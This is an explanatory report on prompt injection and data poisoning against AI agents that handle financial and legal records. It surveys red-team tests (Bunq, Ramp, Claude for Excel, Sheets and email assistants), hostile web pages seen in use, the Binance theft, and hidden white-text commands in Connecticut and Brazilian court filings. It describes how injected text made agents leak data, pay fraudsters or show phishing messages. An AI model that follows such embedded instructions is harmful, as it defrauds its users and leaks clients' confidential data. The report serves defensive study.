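# Prompt injection and data poisoning against AI agents that handle financial and legal records

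## How AI agents read records and how text can attack them

Prompt injection and data poisoning attack artificial intelligence (AI) systems through the text and data they take in. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data, document store or memory to change its later behaviour or answers. Neither attack requires a stolen password. Banks, accounts departments and law firms now give AI systems transactions, invoices, contracts and court filings to read. Outsiders write much of this material, so anyone who can send one of these organisations a document can get text to its AI system.

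### From a question to a payment

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text. It computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, adds it and repeats. On its own it produces only text. An agent is a language model that can use tools to carry out a task. A tool is any function that the surrounding software will run when the model calls it, such as searching files, sending a message or making a payment. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an agent as a loop in which software prompts the model, acts on the output, perhaps by calling a function that the model has selected, and puts the result into the next prompt. Many agents also keep notes, called memory, from one session to the next.

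A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces an answer. Suppose an employee in an accounts department types "which invoices are due?" The context already holds a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and the software adds the question. The invoices were not in the model's training data, so it first outputs a search request. The software searches the company's document store and pastes the passages it finds into the context. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). NIST illustrates it with a financial assistant whose user asks for a company's quarterly net income and then for its operating cash flow. The context for the second question contains the standing instruction, the earlier exchange and extracts from two earnings documents.

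With the invoices in its context, the model answers that three are due this week, including one for £4,200 from a stationery supplier. The employee replies "pay that one". The model produces a request to the payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount, and the software sends the money. The employee never typed the account number, which the model copied from the invoice.

Ordinary financial requests often work this way. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for testing defences against prompt injection, sorts user requests by how fully they specify the task. Among its banking tasks, a question about total spending in March 2022 is fully specified. A request to pay a named bill is not, because the payee and amount are in the file. In another task, the agent must read a landlord's notices and adjust the rent payment accordingly. An agent that ignored every instruction in its documents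 could not perform the bill or rent tasks.

### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

Developers intend agents to give some text more authority than other text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, summarises the intended order from several vendors' documents but cautions that this order is not a standard. In this order, the system prompt outranks the user's message, and retrieved documents, emails and tool responses have no authority at all. By default, text from a lower level must not override an instruction from a higher one, however official it sounds.

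Software marks these levels with tags around each stretch of text, but the tags and text reach the model as one stream of tokens. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage is written than from its tag.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and the attacker types a fragment of it into a form field on a website. If the program pastes that entry straight into a command, the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the entry separately, so the database cannot interpret the entry as an instruction.

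The programmer Simon Willison drew this parallel in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the post that gave prompt injection its name. He hoped for a language model that would take the instruction and the data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already did so, and that text in its data field could still hijack it. In April 2023 Willison added a note that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models of the time.

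NIST still describes the weakness as similar to the one behind SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls that comparison dangerous. Both attribute the weakness to instructions and data travelling in one channel. But a database engine handles commands and entries by different rules, so a programmer can enforce the difference. Inside a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The failure of the model with two input fields supports this view, because separating the inputs achieves little if the model mixes them afterwards.

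David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing them. On this view, the damage depends more on what the agent can do than on how clever the hostile text is. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national cyber security agencies, gives an example from procurement. A company gives an agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

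Researchers can measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building this separation into a model's architecture, uses a test set of 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The experimenter inserts an unrelated instruction, called a probe, into either the instruction part or the data part and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out probes in the instruction part and ignores those in the data part. Separation in a language model is therefore a matter of degree, unlike the all-or-nothing separation of a parameterised query. Because the probes are unrelated to the task, a good score is little evidence of how the model would handle a sentence that an attacker has written to look like a normal part of an invoice.

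### Six attacks on one invoice

The stationery supplier's invoice can serve to tell the main attacks apart.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's own user. For example, a company might use an agent to answer suppliers' questions about their invoices, and a supplier might type a message meant to override the company's rules and obtain a competitor's prices.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in material the agent reads, such as a document, an email or a payment description. Here the invoice contains a sentence telling the agent to pay a different account. The employee who asked about due invoices is the victim, as NIST notes is often the case with this form of attack. The attacker can hide the sentence in white type on a white background, but doesn't need to, according to an article in LLRX, an online publication on law and technology, because instructions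 in visible prose, metadata or a quoted email also work.

Training-data poisoning happens before anyone asks the model a question. If the company trains a model on its past invoices and approvals, a dishonest supplier could try to plant examples that teach the model something false. The result may be a backdoor, a behaviour learned from the poisoned data that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a certain phrase on an invoice. NIST reports that attackers may need to poison only a relatively small part of the data, and that researchers have seen backdoors survive later safety training.

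Retrieval poisoning targets the document store and leaves the model unchanged. The attacker plants passages in the store, such as a forged sheet of supplier terms, so that searches about the supplier return them and they influence the answer. NIST cites an experiment in which one planted document was enough. A planted passage may contain an instruction or only false information, so this attack can overlap with the others.

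Memory poisoning plants false entries in the notes an agent keeps. While reading a malicious invoice, for example, the agent might save a note that the supplier has changed banks. Next month it would find the note among its own records, even if someone had deleted the invoice.

The last kind of attack, false information, contains no instructions. It misleads the agent with false evidence, such as an invoice that lists goods that never arrived or gives a fraudster's account number instead of the supplier's. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still pay the invoice. A human clerk might pay it too, since this kind of fraud is much older than AI.

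| Attack | Where the hostile text sits | When it acts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | In the attacker's own message to the agent | At once | Usually until the conversation ends |
| Indirect prompt injection | In a document, email or payment description | When the agent reads it | For that task, and again at each new reading |
| Training-data poisoning | In the model's training data | After training, sometimes only on a trigger | Until the operator retrains or replaces the model |
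| Retrieval poisoning | In the document store | When a search returns the passage | Until someone removes it |
| Memory poisoning | In the agent's saved notes | In later sessions | Until someone deletes the note |
| False-information attack | In a record the agent treats as evidence | When the agent relies on it | Until someone checks the facts |

An attacker can combine these attacks. The false note about the supplier's bank may begin as an indirect prompt injection in the invoice and end as memory poisoning, so whoever cleans up has to check both the invoice and the agent's memory. In finance, training and operation can also overlap. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, place data poisoning in the training and updating of a financial system and prompt injection in its daily operation, but they stress that firms retrain such systems continuously. The customer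 records a system reads today may therefore be used to train it next month.

### Early history

Poisoning is the older of the two ideas. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces the earliest examples to 2006–2010. In one, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained ordinary words, which made it classify legitimate email as spam. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), which studied a widely used type of classifier, defined poisoning as injecting specially crafted points into the training data. The best-known public case was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that imitated the people who talked to it on Twitter. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because users had taught it to post racist remarks.

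Prompt injection became possible only once models could follow written instructions. The security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The company first called it "command injection", according to Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*. An outside account, Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), also dates the first report to May, crediting it to Jon Cefalu, and credits the first public demonstration to Riley Goodside in September. Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an order, and the model obeyed it. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, 12 September. Within the week, Twitter users were making a recruitment company's bot repeat whatever they liked.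 Willison's *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) contrasted the new flaw with SQL injection, which he knew how to fix.

In those first examples, the attacker addressed the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect injection. They showed that text on a web page, even if invisible to the user, could redirect Microsoft's Bing Chat when the user had the page open. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program. The consequences they listed included fraud, data theft and emails that spread an injection from one inbox to the next. They also foresaw memory poisoning, in which an injection could survive between sessions if the system copied it into memory. They demonstrated that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would succeed.

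### What is different about finance and law

Accounts departments have to read invoices, and litigators have to read the other side's filings. Zeng and colleagues observe that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels, so a hostile document may arrive by the same route as an honest one. The sender also has a direct interest in the result, such as a payment, a concession or a look at an opponent's file.

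Mistakes in these fields can be hard to undo. For example, a bank may be unable to recall a transfer once the money has moved on. Zeng and colleagues write that a financial model's output often triggers further automatic steps, such as blocking a transaction or approving credit, before anyone checks it.

Exfiltration means moving confidential data to someone not entitled to it. For a lawyer, it may also breach professional duty, because Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules requires lawyers to protect client information. The LLRX article argues that an agent's part in a leak would not excuse the lawyer, who would be judged on whether they had weighed the risk reasonably, limited the agent's authority and supervised its work. The article recommends agents only for bounded, reversible tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies are stricter and advise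 organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, which would rule out most client files and payments.

### Two rates for judging attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two shares can differ widely, so the rate means little without its unit. If an attacker sends 100 hostile invoices to each of ten companies and one gets through at each, the rate is 1 percent per invoice and 100 percent per company. Real tests show the same effect. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four automated attack services against ten applications, including a banking assistant that handles account inquiries and payments. The services had success rates between 21.0 and 25.4 percent, but together they broke the security policy in 18 of the 46 test scenarios, or 39 percent.

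Zhou and colleagues also require evidence of what actually happened. An agent may say it has sent a confidential file when it has sent nothing, so a leak counts only if protected information reached an unauthorised recipient. An attack that timed out does not show that the agent resisted it.

A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk when an attacker can easily make many attempts. The LLRX article gives an example in which each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01 percent and the attacker makes *n* = 10,000 of them. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 63 percent. As the article acknowledges, this assumes the attempts are independent. Real attempts seldom are, and sending 10,000 copies of a sentence that the agent reliably ignores adds almost nothing to the risk. An adaptive attacker, who changes approach after seeing how a defence responds,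 may need far fewer attempts to succeed.

A guard is a separate classifier or model that checks text for injected instructions, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 documents a month, five of them hostile, and its guard catches four of the five with a false positive rate of 1 percent. The guard will also flag about 100 harmless documents, so whoever reviews the warnings will open about 25 harmless documents for each hostile one.

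## Documented attacks on financial assistants and payment agents

Most of the well-documented attacks on financial agents are tests run by security companies. Criminals have also planted hostile text on live web pages to target agents that can spend money, but the researchers who found those pages did not find an agent that had paid. The largest confirmed loss involving an AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, and nothing in the public record shows that the attackers used prompt injection.

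Tests, planted text and confirmed losses are different kinds of evidence. A test shows that an attack can work against a particular product on a particular day, while planted text shows that someone is attempting an attack. To confirm a loss, an investigator has to establish who lost money or data and trace the loss to the attack.

### A two-cent transfer at Bunq

Bunq is a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, and its app includes an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how the security company Blue41 used a €0.02 transfer to turn that assistant into a channel for phishing.

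The testers, acting as the attacker, sent two cents to the target account and put the hostile text in the description field, where a payer would normally write "lunch" or an invoice number. They had to do nothing else, and the attack needed no malware, access to the customer's phone or conversation with the customer.

The text stayed in the transaction history until the customer opened the app and made a routine request, such as to see recent transactions. The software fetched the records, including the two-cent transfer, and put them into the model's context. The model followed the text in the description field as an instruction, and its reply showed the customer what looked like a request from the bank to reconfirm their identity.

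Many customers have learned to distrust emails and text messages that claim to come from their bank, but the bank's own assistant produced this message inside the bank's app. An ordinary phisher would first have to steal real transactions and other details of the customer's account to mention them, whereas the assistant could add them without the attacker ever seeing them.

The harm would have come if the customer had believed the message and handed over their login details. Vissers and Van hamme do not report that the assistant itself moved any money. An assistant that can only read records and answer questions can therefore still help a fraudster, although Vissers and Van hamme expect the danger to grow once an assistant can also operate accounts.

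Bunq already had guards to filter injected text. In Blue41's illustration, a filter catches a crude injection with high confidence but has trouble distinguishing a more careful one from ordinary transaction data when it checks the text alone. The injection that worked contained no stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions. It became dangerous only when the software placed it beside the customer's other records and the model wrote an answer from all of them. One failure does not show how often guards miss hostile text.

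Blue41 and Bunq discussed giving the assistant fewer fields that outsiders can write to, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in its answers and watching for unusual output. They then checked together that Bunq's changes had resolved the vulnerability. The published account does not specify which of these changes Bunq made, how many attempts the testers needed to succeed, or how many they made against the repaired assistant. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that filters are not enough, but the attack did succeed while a filter was running.

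The same weakness could exist wherever a bank's assistant reads text from outsiders. Vissers and Van hamme list payment references, merchant details, support messages, uploaded documents and notes in customer files as examples. Transfers give the defender one advantage, because the bank can identify the sending account, even if it turns out to be stolen. But they are also cheap enough that an attacker could reach 10,000 customers for €200, at two cents each.

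### Spreadsheet assistants that leaked a company's figures

At Bunq, the attacker needed the customer to act on the message. *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, the security company PromptArmor's account of its own test, describes an attack that extracted confidential data without the user having to act on a message. Ramp sells financial software to businesses, and its Sheets AI is an agent that edits spreadsheets.

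In the test, a workbook held a company's confidential financial model. To compare the company's growth with the rest of its industry, the user imported a table of industry statistics from an outside source into a separate tab. The table contained an instruction in white text on a white background. When the user asked for the comparison, the agent followed the instruction. It collected figures from the confidential tab and inserted a formula that requested an image from the attacker's server, with the figures included in the request. The agent did not ask for approval, and the request went out as soon as the formula was in place.

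PromptArmor showed the figures in the receiving server's log, which meets Zhou and colleagues' standard of proof for a leak. The agent didn't need a tool for sending messages. It only needed permission to edit cells, because some spreadsheet formulas contact outside servers. An operator who listed the agent's powers as "read and edit" would have missed its most dangerous one, sending data to outside servers.

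PromptArmor reported the flaw to Ramp on 19 February 2026 and wrote again on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March, saying the report had arrived while the company was moving between disclosure programmes. It announced a fix on 16 March, 25 days after the first report. PromptArmor does not describe the fix or report that any customer's data leaked.

It had found nearly the same problem in Claude for Excel, Anthropic's spreadsheet assistant. That product did ask the user to approve edits, but the approval window did not show the hostile formula. Anthropic added a red warning that appears when a formula can contact an outside server and displays the formula in full. The user can now stop the leak, provided they read and understand the formula.

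PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes a different failure of approval. Users of that extension could require ChatGPT to ask before it edited a workbook, but even then the attack went through without a request for approval. Hostile text in one sheet could expose other workbooks across the victim's account and put a phishing display over the screen. Users had downloaded the extension more than 185,000 times in less than a month.

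In January 2026 Willison described a similar flaw in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, an instruction in one untrusted email made the assistant submit the content of dozens of other messages, some of them financial or legal, to an attacker's online form. The app's security rules allowed it to load images from a Google address that also accepted form submissions, so, as with Ramp, the data left through a feature that nobody had recognized as a way to send it. Superhuman treated the matter as urgent and issued a fix.

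### Web pages written for agents that can pay

In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint found prompt injections that unknown attackers had placed on live web pages. Sewani reported ten examples in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The attackers' aims included financial fraud, destruction of data and theft of the keys that programs use to access online services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

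One of the ten prompt injections contained what Forcepoint called a fully specified PayPal transaction, so an agent with access to a PayPal account would have needed few further details to make the payment. Particle.news' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents* gives the amount as $5,000.

Forcepoint has described the ten texts as working attacks, but OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an entry in a security threat feed, records no confirmed exploitation. Both can be accurate if "working" means only that the text was live and ready for an agent to read. Forcepoint established that people had planted the instructions, but not that an agent had carried them out.

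The number ten also doesn't measure how common such text is. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint's systems flagged pages containing familiar patterns, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. The text in the Bunq test had no such phrase, so this kind of search could easily have missed it. Google published its own search in the same week, drawing on a collection of 2–3 billion crawled pages a month. It concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums and left out social media. Neither search covered the private emails, invoices and payment descriptions that a finance department's agent reads.

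Sewani told Infosecurity Magazine that the harm grows with the AI system's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk. That must be right for unauthorised payments, but it understates the risk of fraud in general, because the Bunq assistant caused harm in the test by summarising.

The security company Zscaler found two campaigns that planted text in web pages, then exposed a test agent to those pages to see whether the text worked. It reported the findings in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026).

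The first campaign used a website that posed as documentation for a Python software library. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help with an error would probably find it. In hidden text, the attacker told the agent that buying a $3 developer licence would fix the error. The page offered payment by card or by a transfer of about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a transfer, it generated a worthless key. The attacker also used the visible part of the page to ask human developers for the same payment, so the fraud did not depend on AI.

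The attacker put some of the instructions into structured metadata, which normally helps search engines interpret a page. Zscaler suggests that agents may give this metadata more weight than ordinary text, but says this varies by agent. Its researchers also traced ten software repositories to the same attacker, each linked to a similar site. On some of these sites, the attacker asked agents for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses.

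In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that the attacker deliberately kept the payments between $1 and $5. Payments that small might not set off fraud alerts and would fit within most agents' spending limits. If Banker is right, a cap on each payment limits the damage but does not prevent the fraud.

The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the page requested. Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier frauds. The wallet therefore provides no evidence that any agent paid, though an agent could have paid by card, which would not appear there.

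For its own test, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with no real money and no spending limit. Four of the 26 language models it tried in this agent (15 percent) made the payment: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate per attempt is unknown because Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model, and a model that did not pay might have paid on another run. Zscaler calls the result "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a sandbox without real money. Still, the test shows that text written by a real criminal could make some available models pay.

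The second campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site instructed models to treat the site as the authoritative DeBank address and included invented signs of trust, such as a user rating of 9.9 out of 10. The page did not request payment and was probably meant to make assistants send people to the fake site.

Zscaler asked the same number of models which addresses they trusted. None accepted the fake DeBank site when they could compare it with the genuine one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the models had other web sources but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when they had only the fake site. The models' judgement depended on what else was in the context, so an agent is more likely to reject a fake site if the firm gives it the correct address of its bank or broker than if the agent has to search for the address.

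### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The theft from Binance is far larger than any in the other cases. Binance published the findings of its investigation on 3 November 2026, and Muncaster (2026) sets them out in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

The attack started in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Apple computers. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had identified the engineer's role and colleagues.

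In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, they posed as a nonexistent company and held several interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. They then asked the engineer to download a coding assignment, which infected the engineer's work computer.

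On 20 October, working through the second engineer's computer, the attackers used an internal Binance AI tool to compromise the computers of the first engineer and a third, who also worked on wallets. On the first engineer's computer they found a token for deploying software on Binance's systems. On 29 October they logged on to the third engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials and ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from the wallets.

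Within four minutes, five wallets had sent out 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. Transfers of other currencies followed, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance's response led to about $2.85 billion being frozen, and the company says it is repaying customers. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

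Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but press accounts of its report do not explain what the tool was for, what permissions it had or how it gave the attackers access to two more computers. Several different events would fit the description. The tool may have been able to run commands on colleagues' machines, and the attackers could have used it as the second engineer might have. That would be misuse of stolen access, and an ordinary administration program with the same permissions would have worked equally well. It was direct prompt injection if they typed a message that made the tool break its operator's rules, or indirect prompt injection if they left text for a colleague's agent to read.

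Binance's reported statements contain no evidence of either form of injection. After the theft, Binance rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which best fits stolen access, although a company might well do the same after an injection. Until Binance publishes more, the theft belongs among attacks that used a victim's AI tool, not among prompt injections.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps: a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he says. He calls the theft the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own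 AI tools.

His account gives the tool a smaller role than some of the coverage did. Constantin first reports that the hackers used the tool to take control of Binance's wallets. But in her own timeline, the tool gave them access to two developers' systems, and they completed the attack nine days later with the stolen credentials and the script. Even this smaller role is a warning to anyone responsible for an agent, because if the attackers gave the tool ordinary commands from an employee's computer, a guard that searches incoming documents for hostile instructions would have found nothing.

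### Which cases are losses

The table sorts the main cases by the strength of the evidence.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Source of the hostile text | What the AI system could do | Established harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunq assistant | Researcher test | Blue41, in a transfer description | Read account records and answer the customer | None reported outside the test | Bunq made changes and checked them with Blue41 |
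| Ramp Sheets AI | Researcher test | PromptArmor, in an imported table | Read and edit a workbook without approval | None reported outside the test | Ramp announced a fix on 16 March 2026 |
| Claude for Excel | Researcher test | PromptArmor, in an imported table | Read and edit a workbook with approval | None reported outside the test | Anthropic added a warning that shows the whole formula |
| Forcepoint's ten texts | Real attempts | Unknown authors, on web pages | Depends on the agent that visits | None confirmed | No single product to repair |
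| Fake Python library | Real attempt, then a sandbox test | Unknown attacker, on a web page | Browse and pay, in Zscaler's test | No matching payment in the wallet | Zscaler published the addresses of the sites |
| Fake DeBank site | Real attempt, then a sandbox test | Unknown attacker, on a web page | Judge which addresses to trust, in Zscaler's test | None confirmed | Zscaler published the address |
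| Binance | Confirmed loss, with no evidence of prompt injection | None reported | Not disclosed | Theft of about $6.3 billion | Binance rebuilt the tool, its access controls and the wallet system |

None of these cases is a confirmed financial loss from prompt injection, though such losses may have happened. A developer whose agent spent $3 on a useless licence might never notice. A bank customer who gave their password in response to a false message would report fraud, but the bank could trace it to the assistant only if it had kept a record of what the assistant displayed.

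That gap in the evidence makes it possible to publish figures that nobody can check. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes "financial losses" to the two campaigns that Zscaler found. Zscaler reported no such losses, and the monitor labels the summary as AI-generated. The Coders Blog's *Ramp's AI Exposes Financials* describes PromptArmor's test as an incident in which "attackers" tricked the product. Anyone who compiled a total from pages like these would wrongly count one test and two attempts as three successful crimes.

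Duplicate reports and mixed currencies cause further errors. Blue41 also has a version of the Bunq write-up that omits the bank's name and gives the transfer as €0.01 in a caption and €0.02 in the text, so one test can look like two. The "$8b" in AsiaOne's headline is in Singapore dollars and refers to the same theft as the US$6.3 billion elsewhere. Some totals might also subtract the $2.85 billion in frozen assets. Because the Binance theft is so large, any total for "AI attacks" that includes it is almost useless for measuring prompt injection.

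A firm deciding how much to spend on protecting an agent should ignore any loss total that does not identify the victims, the sums and the investigation that traced each loss to hostile text. It can estimate its exposure better from its own records, starting with how much money the agent could send and how much confidential data it could reveal before anyone noticed.

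## Documented attacks on legal AI tools and courts

Courts have better evidence of real prompt injection than banks do, because a court filing names whoever submitted it and stays on the record. By November 2026, Brazilian courts had found 83 cases of hidden commands in legal proceedings, and a judge in Connecticut had sanctioned a litigant for hiding commands. No published account of these cases shows that a hidden command changed a ruling. The most dangerous result so far came from a test in which a security company made a legal research assistant show its user a fake login window.

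In November 2025, Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, asked whether litigants would hide instructions in their filings to influence the AI tools that courts were starting to adopt. According to Lee and Wood's *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (2026), Schlegel called this a thought exercise and hoped he would be wrong.

### White text in a Connecticut lawsuit

Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination, among other claims. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default, which asks a court to rule against a party that has failed to respond as the rules require. The court clerk had already denied an earlier one. Elliott added a message in tiny white type on the white page for any AI system that might review the document. He told it to agree with his filing and to treat the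 clerk's denial as an error to correct. A second filing contained a shorter version of the message.

Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. was reading Elliott's filing on paper, where white text doesn't show. He noticed more blank space than in Elliott's other filings, looked more closely, and found the hidden text. He ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him not to conceal text in court documents. On the morning of the hearing, Elliott filed another document with a hidden greeting and a hidden link to a video, according to the decision that Berman quotes at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*.

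At the hearing, Elliott described the first message as an audit to find out whether anyone was reading his filings, since some of the court's orders had contained only the word "DENIED". He said the later messages were a joke, but Spader did not believe him.

Elliott gave the news site 404 Media a fuller defence for its article *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. He argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would discover the instruction, and if it did use AI, the audit would have confirmed it. His argument omits the possibility that mattered most to the defendant, that a tool could follow the instruction and slant a summary in Elliott's favour without anyone noticing. He could also have run an audit without asking for agreement.

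404 Media also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT denied the motion and, when the reporters asked about a prompt injection, answered that it had noticed and ignored the text. A model's own account of what influenced it is weak evidence. The site reports only one trial and no comparison with a clean copy of the motion, so there is no way to tell whether the hidden text affected the decision.

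### Why the judge punished a failed attempt

Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, and Spader had decided the motion from a printed copy, so the instruction had no effect. He still sanctioned Elliott, writing in his decision of 6 August 2026 that "the wrong lies in the attempt."

Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a message one side sends the judge without the other side's knowledge. Courts forbid such messages because the other side can't answer an argument it hasn't seen. The defendant's lawyers had Elliott's file, but a person reading it would have seen only the visible page. Spader wrote that a filing rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Elliott could have raised the court's possible use of AI in ordinary type, where the defendant could respond. Spader treated Elliott's decision to hide the message as evidence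 of a malicious purpose.

The comparison to whispering to the judge fits best when the tool belongs to the court. Elliott had addressed any AI that read the document, including one used by the defendant's lawyers, and misleading an opponent's tool is closer to tampering with the opponent's work. Spader's wider principle covers both cases, because he considered it wrong to plant a concealed command for any tool a reader might use.

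Connecticut's existing rule on AI in court documents did not cover Elliott's conduct. Practice Book § 4-9, in force since June 2026, requires people who use generative AI to verify its output. It addresses the problem made famous by *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which New York lawyers filed citations that ChatGPT had invented. In *When the Filing Talks to the Machine*, Kumar and Kumar (2026) contrast the *Mata* lawyers, who carelessly relied on bad output, with Elliott, who deliberately corrupted the input to other people's tools.

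The filer could have obeyed the verification rule by checking every visible citation and still hidden an instruction beneath the text, because the rule governs what a filer's own tool has written. Spader therefore relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings, which he held did not depend on a rule naming the conduct.

Rules on output leave a similar gap for the person reading a document. If a hidden instruction makes an AI tool leave a weakness in the other side's argument out of a summary, a lawyer won't discover this by checking for false citations. The lawyer would have to read the original, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Lee and Wood write that most current AI policies have the same limitation and advise firms to inspect documents before a tool reads them.

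Spader imposed a narrow penalty that let the lawsuit continue: he withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper and in person. The law firm Alston & Bird expects this to prevent further injections because the tactic is inherently digital. Elliott objected that light grey text could survive on paper and enter the system when court staff scanned it. This could happen, although a careful human reader can also see text that prints.

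The decision does not forbid AI. Judge Spader cited a Brazilian ruling on hidden text in support, and he used Google's Gemini to translate it. That ruling reproduces the hidden command, so Gemini processed a prompt injection if it received the whole document. A court that does not use AI on filings may still give outside documents to an AI tool.

### Two lawyers in Parauapebas

On 12 May 2026, the Third Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, issued the ruling that Spader had translated. A worker had asked the court to recognise him as an employee and award him severance, overtime and hazard pay, with R$842,500.87 in dispute. The two lawyers who signed the claim had included a command, in a line of white text on a white background, for any AI to contest the claim only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received.

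Brazil's labour courts use an AI system called Galileu, which the regional labour court in Rio Grande do Sul developed and the national council for labour courts then extended to the rest of the country. An inventory from TRT-14, another regional labour court, lists Galileu's functions as reading filings, generating reports and helping to draft decisions. A hostile instruction that Galileu followed could therefore have shaped the draft that reached the judge.

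Most accounts, including Marques's *Prompt injection* and Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, credit Galileu with finding the text. Lee and Wood add that the system stopped the text before the model processed it. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* instead credits the judge with revealing the text by changing its colour. Both accounts could be true if Galileu raised the warning and the judge then confirmed it.

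Lee and Wood correctly conclude that the screening held, but the injected line was in capital letters and addressed artificial intelligence by name, which made it about as easy to detect as possible. The case does not show how Galileu would handle a passage that resembled ordinary legal argument.

In Brazilian procedure, the defendant contests the claim, so the command's wording makes most sense as an instruction to an AI tool drafting the defendant's reply. The command may therefore not have been meant for Galileu. Sagin thinks it was aimed at the defendant, the defendant's lawyer or the court. The defendant never responded to the lawsuit, and the worker won part of his claim.

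The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior, held, as Spader would three months later, that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, whether or not any AI followed its instructions. He fined them 10 percent of the amount in dispute, about R$84,250 or US$16,000, which was half the legal maximum. He also reported them to the state bar and to the regional court's disciplinary office.

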